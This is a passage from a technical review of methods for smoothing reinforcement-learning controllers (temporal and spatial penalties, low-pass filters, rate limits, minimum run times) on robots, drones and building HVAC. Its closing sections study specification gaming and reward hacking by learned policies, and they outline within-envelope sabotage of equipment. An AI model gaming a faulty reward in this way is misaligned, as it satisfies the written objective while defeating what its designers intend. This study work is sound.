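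The penalty is less effective on the backflip because it doesn't limit changes over time. The matrix $K_t$ can differ greatly from one step to the next, and the body's state changes quickly during a flip, so the commands can jump even if each matrix is small. The method also needs a recorded movement to imitate, which isn't available when controlling a building or a valve.

LCP may have performed poorly because its penalty was too weak. Xie and colleagues gave it the same weight of 10, but their printed formula omits the division by $\sigma^4$. With their exploration noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the average penalty would then be $10 \times 0.01\,\|J\|^2$, a hundredth of the penalty in their own method. If their code follows that formula, the comparison shows little about how LCP performs at a suitable weight.

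### CATS: smoothing only along the path

CATS, which Ahn and colleagues presented in October 2026, drops the spatial term altogether. Its name stands for Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness, and its penalty is the mean squared difference between the commands for successive states:

$$L_T = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(s) - \mu(s')\|^2$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and $\mu$ is the policy's command without exploration noise. A spatial penalty would also restrict responses in directions away from the plant's path, where a sharp response sometimes earns more reward.

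The obvious objection is that sensor noise can push an observation in any direction. Ahn and colleagues answer it partly with a proof. Suppose two different states $u$ and $v$ can both lead to the same next state $s'$. The temporal penalty pulls the commands for $u$ and $v$ towards the command for $s'$, and so towards each other. To measure the effect, take a next state as it occurs in training, draw $u$ and $v$ independently from the states that lead to it, and define

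$$L_S = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(u) - \mu(v)\|^2$$

The claim is that $L_S \le 2L_T$. For a given $s'$, let $m$ be the average command over the states that lead to it. The usual split of a squared error into variance and bias gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(u) - \mu(s')\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(u) - m\|^2 + \|m - \mu(s')\|^2$$

Two independent draws differ, in mean square, by twice the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(u) - \mu(v)\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(u) - m\|^2$$

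Combining the two and averaging over all next states gives

$$L_T = \tfrac12 L_S + \mathbb{E}\,\|m - \mu(s')\|^2 \ge \tfrac12 L_S$$

For example, suppose two equally likely states lead to the same next state, and the policy's command is 0.2 in one, 0.6 in the other and 0.4 in the next state. Then $L_T$ is 0.04. Two independent draws from the first two commands differ by 0.4 half the time and are equal otherwise, so $L_S$ is 0.08, twice $L_T$. If the next command were 0.5, $L_T$ would rise to 0.05 and $L_S$ would stay the same.

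The bound covers only states that share a possible next state. If every state could be reached from just one other, $u$ and $v$ would always be the same state, and the bound would be trivial. Ahn and colleagues get from the bound to spatial smoothness by assuming that nearby states often share next states. This is plausible when the commands or the plant are somewhat random, but it can fail for some quantities. For example, if a robot arm observes the coordinates of a target that stays fixed during each attempt, two states with different targets never lead to the same next state, so the bound doesn't limit how strongly the arm reacts to noise in the target reading. The bound is also an average, so a few states can still have abrupt responses.

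Ahn and colleagues tested the assumption in two ways. First, they recorded 10,000 attempts by each policy and compared the commands for states that led to nearly the same next state. On Hopper with PPO, the mean squared difference between the four closest matches fell from 0.384 without CATS to 0.006 with it, though any policy whose commands vary less overall would show part of this drop. Second, they added noise to the observations and measured how much the commands changed. The CATS policies were about as insensitive to noise as those from several methods with a spatial penalty, except on the landing task with SAC.

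### Raising the penalty during training

A strong temporal penalty can prevent a policy from finding good behaviour in the first place. CATS therefore starts with no penalty and raises it steadily. After $k$ of $K$ training steps, the loss is

$$L_{RL} + \frac{k}{K}\,\lambda L_T$$

where $L_{RL}$ is the algorithm's ordinary loss and $\lambda$ is the final weight, the only setting that CATS adds.

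The rising weight made the largest difference on Ant with SAC, where the ordinary policy had a return of 3,656. The return fell to 2,572 with the full weight from the start and to 3,129 with half the weight throughout. With the rising weight, it reached 4,251, and the commands were almost as smooth as with the constant half weight. The rising weight gave a higher return than both constant weights in five of six combinations of task and algorithm.

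### How well CATS performed

Ahn and colleagues trained ten policies for each combination of five tasks and two algorithms. The table shows the averages without and with CATS.

| Task | PPO return | PPO smoothness score | SAC return | SAC smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,411 → 2,973 | 1.46 → 0.13 | 3,656 → 4,251 | 2.29 → 0.56 |
| Hopper | 2,658 → 3,002 | 1.16 → 0.22 | 2,656 → 3,046 | 1.51 → 0.26 |
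| LunarLander | 221 → 227 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 276 → 278 | 0.42 → 0.20 |
| Pendulum | −218 → −184 | 0.47 → 0.34 | −149 → −149 | 0.98 → 0.29 |
| Walker | 3,510 → 4,071 | 1.68 → 0.41 | 4,189 → 4,714 | 1.27 → 0.42 |

The smoothness score fell by 63.2% on average. The largest reduction was 91.3%, on Ant with PPO, and the smallest was 7%, on the landing task with PPO. The return did not fall in any of the ten cases. Ahn and colleagues note that CATS was the only method they tested that never lowered the average return on Ant, Hopper or Walker. ASAP's only drop on those tasks was 2%, on Ant with SAC, which is far less than the uncertainty in the averages, so this distinction means little.

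They then added noise to the observations on Hopper and Walker, up to half of each reading's normal standard deviation. At every noise level, the CATS policies were smoother than the ordinary ones and received more reward. At the highest level on Hopper with SAC, the CATS policy received a reward of 1,846, compared with 1,114 for the ordinary policy.

But the noise removed much of CATS's advantage in smoothness. In that test, its score rose more than fivefold, from 0.26 to 1.43, while the score for CAPS rose by about half, from 1.24 to 1.88. On Walker with PPO, CAPS started out rougher than CATS but was smoother at the three highest noise levels. These results are consistent with the spatial term in CAPS giving some protection that CATS lacks.

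CATS made training on Walker with PPO 19.8% slower. The other methods they timed added between 28.6% and 83.5%.

For the hardware test, Ahn and colleagues trained PPO, CAPS and CATS policies in simulation to move a Franka arm to a target or to place a cube on a table. The policies received camera images, the target's coordinates and the arm's joint readings. For each method and task, the researchers picked the policy with the best success rate in simulation and ran it on the real arm without further training.

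| | Reached within 10 cm | Reached within 5 cm | Cube placed | Smoothness score, reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 4 of 10 | 6.10 |
| CAPS | 18 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 10 | 0.08 |
| CATS | 26 of 36 | 6 of 36 | 5 of 10 | 0.11 |

To succeed at reaching, the arm had to stay near the target for a full second, which the plain PPO policy's oscillation prevented. Oscillation mattered less in placing the cube because the arm didn't have to hold its position afterwards. Both smoothing methods, CAPS and CATS, outperformed plain PPO at reaching by a convincing margin, but the difference between them is unconvincing because the comparison used only one policy per method. Even with smoothing, the arm usually missed the 5-centimetre target that it had almost always hit in simulation, so jitter was only part of the problem. The experiment did not measure motor current or temperature.

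### Are spatial penalties needed?

The drone provides the best evidence for a spatial penalty on real hardware. With only the temporal term, the smoothness score was seven times as high as with both terms, and the drone drew 56% more current. The drone's policy sent commands so quickly that the state hardly changed between them, and most of the difference between successive observations may have been sensor noise. A spatial penalty should help most in such conditions. But the spatial term alone gave the worst tracking of all the controllers, and Mysore and colleagues noticed that it pushed the motor commands into separate bands.

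Kwak and Hwang also found that adding their spatial term to the temporal term from CAPS lowered the smoothness score by a further 37% on Hopper and 55% on Walker, with slightly higher returns. The choice of spatial term mattered a lot. When added to the temporal term from Grad-CAPS, L2C2's spatial term lowered the score by only 5% on average, while CAPS's lowered it by 15% but cut the return on Hopper from 2,963 to 2,264.

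These experiments don't show whether a heavier temporal penalty would have done as well. Any second penalty adds to the total smoothing, and neither group strengthened the temporal term to compensate. Ahn and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training policies with only the temporal or only the spatial term of CAPS, at several weights, and comparing those with similar smoothness scores. The returns were about equal under moderate smoothing, but under strong smoothing the temporal policies kept much more of their return. However, this comparison used clean observations, where a spatial penalty helps least.

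Lee, Cao and colleagues dropped the spatial term in 2024, saying that Mysore and colleagues had found the temporal term more influential. The drone results don't support that reading, since policies with only the spatial term were three times as smooth as those with only the temporal term.

On present evidence, a temporal penalty is enough for simulated walking robots with good sensors, and probably for an arm that receives commands at a moderate rate. For a machine with noisy sensors and a very high command rate, the drone results still support using both. Testing CATS on that drone would help show whether both are needed.

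Almost all of these comparisons come from researchers who invented one of the methods being compared. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ separately for each task, but took the settings for CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP from the earlier work on ASAP. Ko and colleagues also ran the five rival methods themselves when testing their own. Kwak and Hwang also co-wrote the paper on CATS, so the same laboratory produced the best simulated evidence on both sides within a year. This suggests that they are open to competing approaches, but the advantage in practice will probably still be smaller than the published tables suggest.

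### The cost of too much smoothing

The tracking task shows why heavy smoothing makes a policy sluggish. Suppose the task charges $(e - a)^2$ for a command $a = ke$, and the designer adds a squared spatial penalty with weight $\lambda$ and noise size $\sigma$. If $V$ is the mean squared error that the policy encounters, the best slope minimises

$$V(1-k)^2 + \lambda\sigma^2 k^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{V}{V + \lambda\sigma^2}$$

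Without the penalty, the ideal slope is 1. With typical errors of 0.1, noise of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1, it drops to 0.5, so each command removes half of the remaining error. With a weight of 3, each command removes a quarter. Smaller errors reduce $V$ and lower the slope further, so the penalty interferes most with fine corrections.

The effect on a manipulation task can be large. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, used reinforcement learning to correct the commands of a simulated robot arm that had learned by imitation to fit a square nut onto a peg. They tested each policy from 150 starting layouts and measured jerk on the successful attempts.

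| Policy | Success rate | Mean jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned corrections, no smoothing | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| With weak CAPS | 96.0% | 29.7 |
| With strong CAPS | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, no smoothing | 98.7% | 19.7 |

Weak CAPS improved both measures slightly. Strong CAPS cut the jerk by 41%, but the arm failed in more than a quarter of its attempts. The strong setting multiplied the temporal weight by 10 and the spatial weight by 50, and doubled the noise, so it isn't clear which change caused the failures. A setting between the two may offer a better compromise, but none was tested.

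Yu and colleagues achieved nearly the same low jerk without any penalty. Their method leaves the original policy's weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of internal numbers that the policy converts into commands. The output therefore stays close to the smooth movements the policy learned from people.

Some tasks need an abrupt policy. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) notes that the best policy for swinging up a pendulum isn't smooth, so a tight enough Lipschitz limit excludes every good policy. With a moderate limit, however, the policy kept the pendulum upright when the researchers deliberately disturbed its observations, while the policy without a limit did not.

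Smoothing can also make training less reliable. In Kwak and Hwang's cube-lifting task, ASAP hardly changed the average return but doubled its spread, because some training runs failed to learn the task properly.

### Smoothness without a model of damage

All of these methods reduce variation in general. They do not account for which command changes harm the equipment, and their penalties can be far out of proportion to the damage.

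A squared temporal penalty is 64 times as large when a compressor goes from 50% to 90% power as when it drops from 5% to zero, although only the drop leads to a restart. For a geared joint, the penalty on a small torque change is the same whether or not the torque reverses and makes the teeth knock.

Slow valve travel incurs little penalty, although it wears the packing as much as sudden strokes of the same length. Grad-CAPS penalizes a slow, steady stroke only where it reverses direction.

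The formulas above also give a strong hip motor and a fragile ankle gear the same weight. A designer could instead weight each actuator by how quickly it wears. That would suit damage that grows steadily with the size of a movement, such as packing wear.

A penalty on changes in the network's output would not prevent frequent compressor starts. Suppose the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the compressor runs whenever the number exceeds 0.5. An output that alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 incurs almost no penalty because it barely changes, yet it restarts the compressor at every second command. Adding the number of starts to the loss would not help either, because the count changes only in whole steps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction in which to adjust the weights.

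## Filtering, limiting and slowing the commands

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and use an action filter, a fixed rule that alters commands before they reach the actuator. A filter can guarantee behavior that a reward or a training loss can only encourage. For example, a timer can block a compressor from restarting for ten minutes, however poorly the policy has learned.

Five devices are common:

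- A low-pass filter sends the actuator a running average of the commands, which weakens fast changes and lets slow ones through.
- A rate limit caps the change from one command to the next.
- A deadband discards a new command unless it differs from the last one by more than a set amount. The engineer chooses this deadband, unlike the mechanical one in a worn valve.
- Minimum run and rest times keep a machine on, or off, for a set period after each switch.
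- A longer decision interval makes the policy send fewer commands, for example one every half hour instead of one every five minutes.

These methods affect wear differently. For example, in the section on measuring movement, valve signal B switches between 49% and 51% open every five minutes, and valve signal C makes a full stroke every hour.

| Device | B, daily travel (points) | C, daily travel (points) |
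|---|---|---|
| None | 576 | 2,400 |
| Low-pass filter, $\beta = 0.8$ | 64 | 2,091 |
| Rate limit, 10 points per step | 576 | 2,400 |
| Deadband, 3 points | 0 | 2,400 |
| One decision every 30 minutes | 96 | 2,400 |

Every method except the rate limit removes most of B's tremor but barely changes C, which wears the packing much faster. The rate limit turns C's sudden strokes into 50-minute ramps, which may protect parts that abrupt forces would damage.

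Minimum run and rest times suit a compressor because they cap the number of starts. With an hour of each, it can start at most 12 times a day. *Holding the Cold* (2026), a study of industrial refrigeration, sets a minimum run time to prevent damage from repeated switching. Its compressors are most efficient at full capacity, which suggests running one at full capacity for the minimum time to cool the rooms below their temperature limit, then leaving it off while they warm up. This is bang-bang control with little cycling, and it works because the rooms store cold. In a building that stores little, the same minimum run time could overcool the rooms.

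### The arithmetic of a low-pass filter

The simplest low-pass filter mixes each new command $a_t$ with its own previous output:

$$y_t = \beta\, y_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, a_t$$

The actuator receives $y_t$. With $\beta = 0.8$, each output is four fifths old output and one fifth new command.

If the command alternates between 1 and −1, the output settles into alternating between $c$ and $-c$, where $c = -0.8c + 0.2$. This gives $c = 1/9$, so the jitter shrinks to a ninth of its original size.

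If the command rises by one unit per step, the output eventually rises at the same rate but $L$ steps late. Substituting $y_t = t - L$ into the formula gives $L = 0.8(L + 1)$, so $L = 4$. In general, the filter multiplies the jitter by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ and adds a lag of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 cuts the jitter to a nineteenth of its unfiltered size but increases the lag to nine steps.

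Four steps last 0.08 seconds on a robot that receives 50 commands a second, and 20 minutes on a valve that receives one every five minutes.

Other averages also reduce jitter at the expense of delay, but in different proportions. A moving average of the last five commands follows a ramp only two steps late and cuts alternating jitter to a fifth of its size. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) compared three kinds of average on a simulated unstable plant. All three made the plant more stable, but the two moving averages delayed the response more than the exponential average, the filter described above. That ranking depends on the filters' settings as well as their types.

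### How the lag can destabilise a loop

A late correction can push a plant in a direction that was right a moment ago. Suppose a controller holds a 1-kilogram mass in place with a force of $-100x - 10v$, where $x$ is the distance from the target and $v$ the speed. The first term pulls the mass back and the second damps its motion. If a filter with time constant $\tau$, roughly its lag in seconds, delays the force, the motion obeys

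$$\tau \frac{d^3x}{dt^3} + \frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + 10\frac{dx}{dt} + 100x = 0$$

The standard stability test for a cubic equation requires $10 > 100\tau$, so the lag $\tau$ must stay below about 0.1 seconds. With $\beta = 0.8$ and 100 commands a second, the lag is 0.04 seconds and the mass settles. At 25 commands a second, the lag is 0.16 seconds and the mass swings more and more widely, although it would settle without the filter.

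In the tracking task, each command moves a point directly, so there is no inertia and the filter can even help. The table shows results for a starting error of 0.3 and the earlier limits of −1 and 1.

| Policy | Without the filter | With $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, $a = e$ | Reaches the target in one step | Overshoots to −0.14, then settles |
| Steep, $a = 10e$ | Alternates forever between 0.3 and −0.7 | Settles after a few dozen steps |
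| Only 1 or −1 | Alternates forever between 0.3 and −0.7 | Never settles; mean absolute error about 0.15 |

The filter makes the steep policy usable but degrades the ideal one. With the two-command policy, it reduces the movement that reaches the actuator to about a ninth and the mean error from 0.5 to 0.15, but the point still oscillates around the target indefinitely.

### Adding a filter after training

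Mysore and colleagues reported that filtering the commands of a well-trained policy made its control worse. A median filter and an exponential average caused slight overshoot and oscillation. With a finite impulse response filter, which sends a weighted sum of recent commands, the policy lost control completely. They suggest that a neural network can fit the plant it trained on too closely and then overcompensate when the plant responds differently.

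The table suggests a simpler explanation for the overshoot. The rule $a = e$ also overshoots, although it is neither a neural network nor overfitted, because it is ideal only for a plant without lag. Mysore and colleagues had also tuned the filters to suit a PID controller, which put the policy at a disadvantage. Their result is a good reason to test a filter before installing it, but it does not show that neural controllers and filters are incompatible.

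Tests on real machines support this reading. In *Sim2Dust* (2025), a wheeled rover had to follow a moving target across gravel resembling the Moon's surface. The policy sent 25 commands a second. The researchers ran it without a filter and then with each of three filters. The first was a moving average of five commands; the second was a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a smooth curve to the last nine commands; and the third was a standard low-pass filter, a fourth-order Butterworth with a cut-off at 2.5 hertz. They measured jerk from the rover's actual motion.

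| Filter | Jerk | Error at 5 cm/s | Error at 15 cm/s | Error at 25 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.3 cm | 3.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Moving average | 33% | 2.2 cm | 3.7 cm | 4.2 cm |
| Savitzky–Golay | 30% | 2.6 cm | 5.0 cm | 64.9 cm |
| Butterworth | 39% | 2.8 cm | 4.3 cm | 4.9 cm |

The moving average removed two thirds of the jerk but reduced accuracy by about half a centimetre at the higher speeds. Training had included random delays of up to three steps between command and movement, so the average's two-step lag was within the range the policy was trained on.

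Lag is probably only part of the reason the Savitzky–Golay filter failed, though *Sim2Dust* attributes the failure to it. If the filter outputs the value at the middle of its nine-command window, it delays slow changes by four steps. The Butterworth filter delays them by about four steps too, yet the rover stayed on course with it. The Savitzky–Golay filter worked acceptably at 5 centimetres a second and failed at 25, so a test at low speed would have missed the problem.

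In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) used the filter worked out above, with $\beta = 0.8$, on a five-tonne skid-steer loader balancing on its front wheels. The policy could balance and drive the loader without the filter but behaved better with it, though they do not say by how much.

This policy was well prepared for a filter because its reward had penalised changes of command, it observed its previous command and a history of sensor readings, and the simulated hydraulics included the real machine's delays. A separate policy swung the loader up onto two wheels by driving at full speed backward, then forward, then backward again. A strong filter would probably have removed momentum that this manoeuvre needs. Xie and colleagues also warn that, in simulated humanoids, filtering reduces high-frequency commands but significantly weakens the response to a push and can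 spoil dynamic movements.

### Training through the filter

The policy can instead train with the filter in place, so that it learns to allow for the lag. The policy then needs to observe the filter's state.

Suppose the error in the tracking task is 0.1. If the filter's last output was 0, a command of 0.5 produces an output of 0.1 and removes the error. If the last output was 0.2, the right command is −0.3, because the old output would carry the point too far on its own. A policy that observes only the error sends the same command in both cases. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the observation contains everything needed to predict what follows (the Markov assumption), and this assumption fails when the policy can't observe the filter's last output.

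In preliminary tests, Mysore and colleagues found that adding a filter to training without this information could prevent learning altogether. When they included the history, they had some success on simple tasks but none on the drone. They suspect that the drone's dynamics were too complex. They also object that a history makes the policy's input much larger, but this objection is weak for simple filters. The filter above needs only one extra number per actuator, its last output. A minimum run time also needs only one, the minutes remaining, and *Holding the Cold* tracks it for each compressor.

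Training through a filter has another drawback, which is that the policy can learn to overdrive it. To make the filter's output jump from $y_{t-1}$ to a chosen value $y^*$, the policy only has to send

$$a_t = y^* + 4\,(y^* - y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a filter moves its output one-fifth of the way to each new command. A policy trained through it can cancel the smoothing by exaggerating every change fivefold, until the command reaches its limits. Even then, a policy that alternates between 1 and −1 moves the actuator back and forth by 2/9 of a unit at every step. If jitter of that size raises the return, training through the filter will not remove it. A movement penalty on the policy's own command discourages the exaggeration, whereas one on the filtered command targets the movement that reaches the actuator.

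A hard limit encourages overdriving more directly, because every request beyond it has the same effect. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) compares the result to the build-up of a PID controller's integral term. If commands at the limit keep earning good rewards, training pushes the centre of the policy's bell curve well past the limit. Almost every random variation then also lands beyond the limit, so the policy stops exploring.

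Despite these problems, several teams have trained policies through filters successfully. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, began without a filter on a policy that had to swing up a pendulum on a motorised cart. In the laboratory, the policy changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped as it changed direction, and its plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. Few reports link a learned controller's switching to a broken part so directly, though the wheel failed suddenly rather than wearing out gradually. In simulation, moderate noise made the policy switch violently.

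They then added a low-pass filter during both training and operation. Its time constant was 0.3 seconds, which at 100 commands a second is equivalent to $\beta \approx 0.97$. The filter limited voltage changes to 67 volts a second, less than a tenth of the rate that preceded the break. The pendulum takes about 1.3 seconds to swing back and forth, and by calculation, a command varying at that frequency still keeps more than half its amplitude after filtering.

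Only one of the policies trained with the filter swung the pendulum up in the laboratory, and its training had also varied three properties of the motor by up to 5%. A separate policy, without the filter, balanced the pendulum once it was upright. Omitting the filter there was probably essential, because a small tilt from upright nearly triples every 0.2 seconds, faster than a filter with a lag of 0.3 seconds could respond.

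Work on legged robots shows how to choose the filter's cut-off frequency. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) trained policies through a first-order 5-hertz filter to imitate the limited speed of real motors. Without the filter, policies learned abrupt motions that only a simulated motor could produce. The robot's trot repeats 1.67 times a second. At that frequency, the filter keeps 95% of the movement and delays it by about 0.03 seconds, but it strongly weakens much faster movements.

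*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) used a 4-hertz Butterworth filter to smooth the commands sent to a two-legged robot. A jumping policy trained without the filter still made the robot jump, but the motion was jittery and the return was lower. A heavier smoothness reward could have replaced the filter, but too much weight on it might have taught the robot to stand still. The researchers kept a smoothness reward alongside the filter because the robot's joints can oscillate even when the commands are smooth.

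A filter can also make up for weak smoothness regularisation. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a two-stage aircraft controller that learns during flight. The first stage sets a target pitch rate and the second moves the control surfaces. With the mildest smoothing penalty on the first stage, the target switched frequently and burdened the actuators. Adding a filter between the stages made the target about as smooth as stricter regularisation did.

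These results suggest that the warning from Mysore and colleagues applies only under particular conditions. Filters have worked when the policy had trained with the filter or with similar delays, and when the filter let through enough of the movement the task needs. For the swinging pendulum, a little over half of that movement was enough. The failure on the drone remains unexplained.

### Limits on a hotel's cooling valves

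In November 2026, two teams described controllers for buildings, both of which depend on fixed limits. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) presents a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool a hotel. Every five minutes, a policy trained with a version of SAC chooses a position for each valve. Three rules that training cannot alter then restrict these choices: a rate limit allows a change of at most 10 points from the last executed command, a hold keeps each position for three cycles, and a 2% deadband discards small changes.

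The controller has run only in shadow mode. From 19 September 2026, the system logged its advice for 104 units without carrying it out, so there are no data yet on valve wear, comfort or energy use under its control.

SAC usually adjusts its entropy bonus automatically during training, raising it whenever the commands vary less than a target. Ali and colleagues found that the rate limit made this target unreachable, so they replaced the automatic adjustment with a fixed schedule.

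On a scale from −1 to 1, the limit confines the next command to a window at most 0.4 wide. Commands within a window of width $w$ have the highest entropy, $\ln w$, when they are spread evenly. The maximum is therefore $\ln 0.4 \approx -0.92$, and it drops to −1.61 when the valve is fully shut, because the window halves. SAC's usual target for a single command is −1. Near either end of the valve's range, no policy can meet this target with the commands that pass the limit. The bonus would keep rising, which rewards increasingly erratic requests without making the valve's movement any more varied.

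The limits still permit up to 28.8 full strokes a day, more than the 24 in signal C. A day has 288 five-minute cycles, and moving 10 points in each adds up to 2,880 points. If the hold allows one move per three cycles, the maximum drops to 960 points, or 9.6 strokes. The deadband doesn't reduce either figure because a 10-point move is well above it. The actual total depends on the policy, whose reward penalises movement.

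The hold also delays the response. At 10 points every 15 minutes, a closed valve takes well over two hours to open fully, which is slow for a meeting room that has just filled up.

The first shadow results show how limits can conceal a policy's behaviour. On fan-coil units, which are small, cool single rooms and were not part of its training, the policy's output was bang-bang. Yet Ali and colleagues also report that the rate limit "barely engages". Both can be true if the policy stays at one extreme for long periods. Shadow operation provides a further reason, because the limit starts from the last executed command, which came from the hotel's existing controls. Once the policy is in charge, the limit would turn each jump between extremes into a gentle ramp at the valve, and a record of valve positions alone would hide the jumps.

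### Two commands an hour in an occupied house

Manjavacas and colleagues relied on a longer decision interval in the Madrid house, where they ran their policy from 24 March to 5 April 2026. The policy kept the rooms comfortable apart from brief overheating, caused mostly by strong sunshine. Its target temperature for the heating water stayed close to 34 °C, and most of the valves were open most of the time.

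They conclude that steady temperatures and half-hourly commands favour continuous running over frequent starts, and could extend the heat pump's life. This is plausible but untested without a count of starts, and the half-hour interval does not limit how many there are. If each command switched the compressor directly, 48 commands a day would allow at most 24 starts, twice as many as the hour-on, hour-off schedule in the opening example. But the policy sets a water temperature, and the heat pump can start and stop its compressor between commands to maintain it. This is more likely in mild spring weather, when the house may need less heat than the compressor produces at its lowest power.

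Since their reward had no wear term, Manjavacas and colleagues suggest penalising starts in future work.

The longer interval had no noticeable drawback in simulation, but it had one in the real house. The valves' relays sometimes lost their wireless connection, and a valve that missed a command could stay in the wrong position until the next command half an hour later.

### When a filter is enough

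A filter is enough when the policy's slower movements are right and the only fault is a small, fast tremor on top of them, as with the rover that used a moving average. An engineer can check this by recording the commands before and after the filter and scoring the filtered controller with the original reward. If the filter removes only small, rapid changes and the controller still scores well at the highest speeds and under the largest disturbances, retraining may add little benefit.

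Fixed limits are also the right tool when the manufacturer specifies what the equipment tolerates. A compressor that needs ten minutes to recover its oil should have a ten-minute minimum run time, however good the policy is. The policy should be trained with this limit in place and receive the timer's value as an input.

A filter merely hides a poor policy when the commands going into it are mostly at their limits, or when the plant keeps swinging around its target after filtering, as it does with the two-command policy. The actuator may move far less, but the policy still isn't controlling the plant properly, and the jitter returns if someone loosens the filter to get a faster response. Researchers can't detect this problem from smoothness scores calculated after the filter. The policy needs retraining, with the limits left in place as a safeguard.

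## The same damage with and without an attacker

A limit between the policy and the actuator applies to every command that passes through it, whoever sent it, so it can also protect equipment from sabotage. A within-envelope attack is deliberate damage using only commands inside the permitted envelope, the set that a system's limits and interlocks accept. The attacker might have stolen an operator's password, for example. The best-known attempt to wear machinery out is Stuxnet, malware that was meant to shorten the life of Iran's uranium centrifuges, according to an expert quoted in Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' techniques, lists "wear on equipment" in *Brute Force I/O* (2020) among the ways repeated changes to a control value can cause failures.

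### The argument step by step

The comparison between such an attack and a rough policy rests on five statements:

1. The limits judge commands one at a time, or compare each command only with the one before.
2. Damage accumulates over a sequence of commands.
3. Some sequences are therefore damaging even though the limits accept every command in them.
4. An attacker looks for such sequences.
5. A learned policy may produce one because its reward is indifferent to the damage.

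Many limits and some security monitoring check each command on its own. For example, MITRE's *Modify Parameter* recommends an alert when someone writes a value outside the safe operating range, or when the command comes from an unapproved source. A minimum run time does limit sequences, because it depends on when the machine last switched. *Detecting Process-Aware Attacks in Sequential Control Systems* infers rules about the order of sensor and actuator events, then monitors whether the plant follows them. But a rule about order doesn't limit wear. If a valve has to open before a pump starts, the plant can repeat that sequence a thousand times a day without breaking the rule.

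The third statement needs an extra condition. If the limits allow a repeating pattern that does average damage $\bar d$ per step, and the part fails when total damage reaches $D_{\max}$, the part lasts $D_{\max}/\bar d$ steps. The pattern is a problem only if that is shorter than the life the owner expects. A compressor that must run for at least an hour and then rest for at least an hour would take at least 34 years to reach the 150,000 starts assumed in the heat-pump study, so no permitted sequence could use up its rated starts early. In a steel part loaded below its fatigue limit, $\bar d$ is zero. The hotel's cooling valves are less protected, since their rate limit alone permits more daily travel than a full stroke every hour.

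"Indifferent" in the last statement means that the damaging sequence can earn the same reward as a gentle one, as with the 144 and 12 daily starts in the opening example, or slightly more, as with an on/off heater scored on squared temperature error.

### Is each failure a failure of specification?

In both cases, the limits have a specification gap because they allow command sequences that shorten the life of equipment the designers wanted to last. An attack also requires a failure of access control that lets someone send commands, whereas a rough policy already has permission to send them.

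The reward influences the policy's commands but not an attacker's. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what the designer intended, and attributes it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Bang-bang control fits this definition when the reward makes extreme commands optimal, as Seyde and colleagues showed it can. The policy that oscillates around its target in the tracking task does not fit, because its oscillation is a fault of learning that earns it less of the stated reward than stopping at the target would.

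*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) classifies tasks by comparing the reward with a hidden performance function that expresses what the designers want. If the two are identical, any failure is a robustness problem, and if they differ, the task is a specification problem. Almost every controller in the earlier sections would fall under specification, because almost every reward leaves out wear. But this classification doesn't identify the cause of a particular failure. Adding a wear term to the tracking task would make stopping at the target more attractive, but stopping was already the best policy without it, so the missing term did not cause the oscillation.

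Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates the difference with a teaching program. A learner crosses a five-by-five grid towards a goal worth 10 points, and falling into a pit ends the attempt. When Jueng replaced the pit's penalty with a reward, first of 5 points and then of 20, the learner ended up in a pit in all ten training runs each time. The grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, and the pit is the better destination only if it is worth more than about 7.8 points. At 20 points, the learner was correctly following a bad reward. At 5 points, the goal was still the better destination, but the pit was closer and ended the attempt before the learner could discover anything better. Jueng at first mistook the 5-point result for reward hacking, another common name for exploiting a faulty reward.

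Nobody can compute the best policy exactly for a drone or a building. The practical substitute is to score a smoother controller with the original reward, as in the test described earlier.

The boundary also depends on what "specification" covers. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment, so by their definition a policy that jitters on a real machine because its simulator had no sensor noise or delay also results from a specification gap, even if its reward was complete. The failure in the tracking task is a fault of learning whether or not the specification includes the environment, because its simulation was exact.

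### What the research on faulty rewards adds

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the reward used in training, often called the proxy, and $J_2$ the expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

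A proxy reward is hackable if one policy earns a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. The schedules with 12 and 144 starts earn the same proxy return, and ties don't count, so this pair alone does not make the reward hackable. If the schedule with 144 starts keeps the room a hundredth of a degree closer to its target, it earns a higher proxy return even though the owner prefers the other schedule, and the definition applies.

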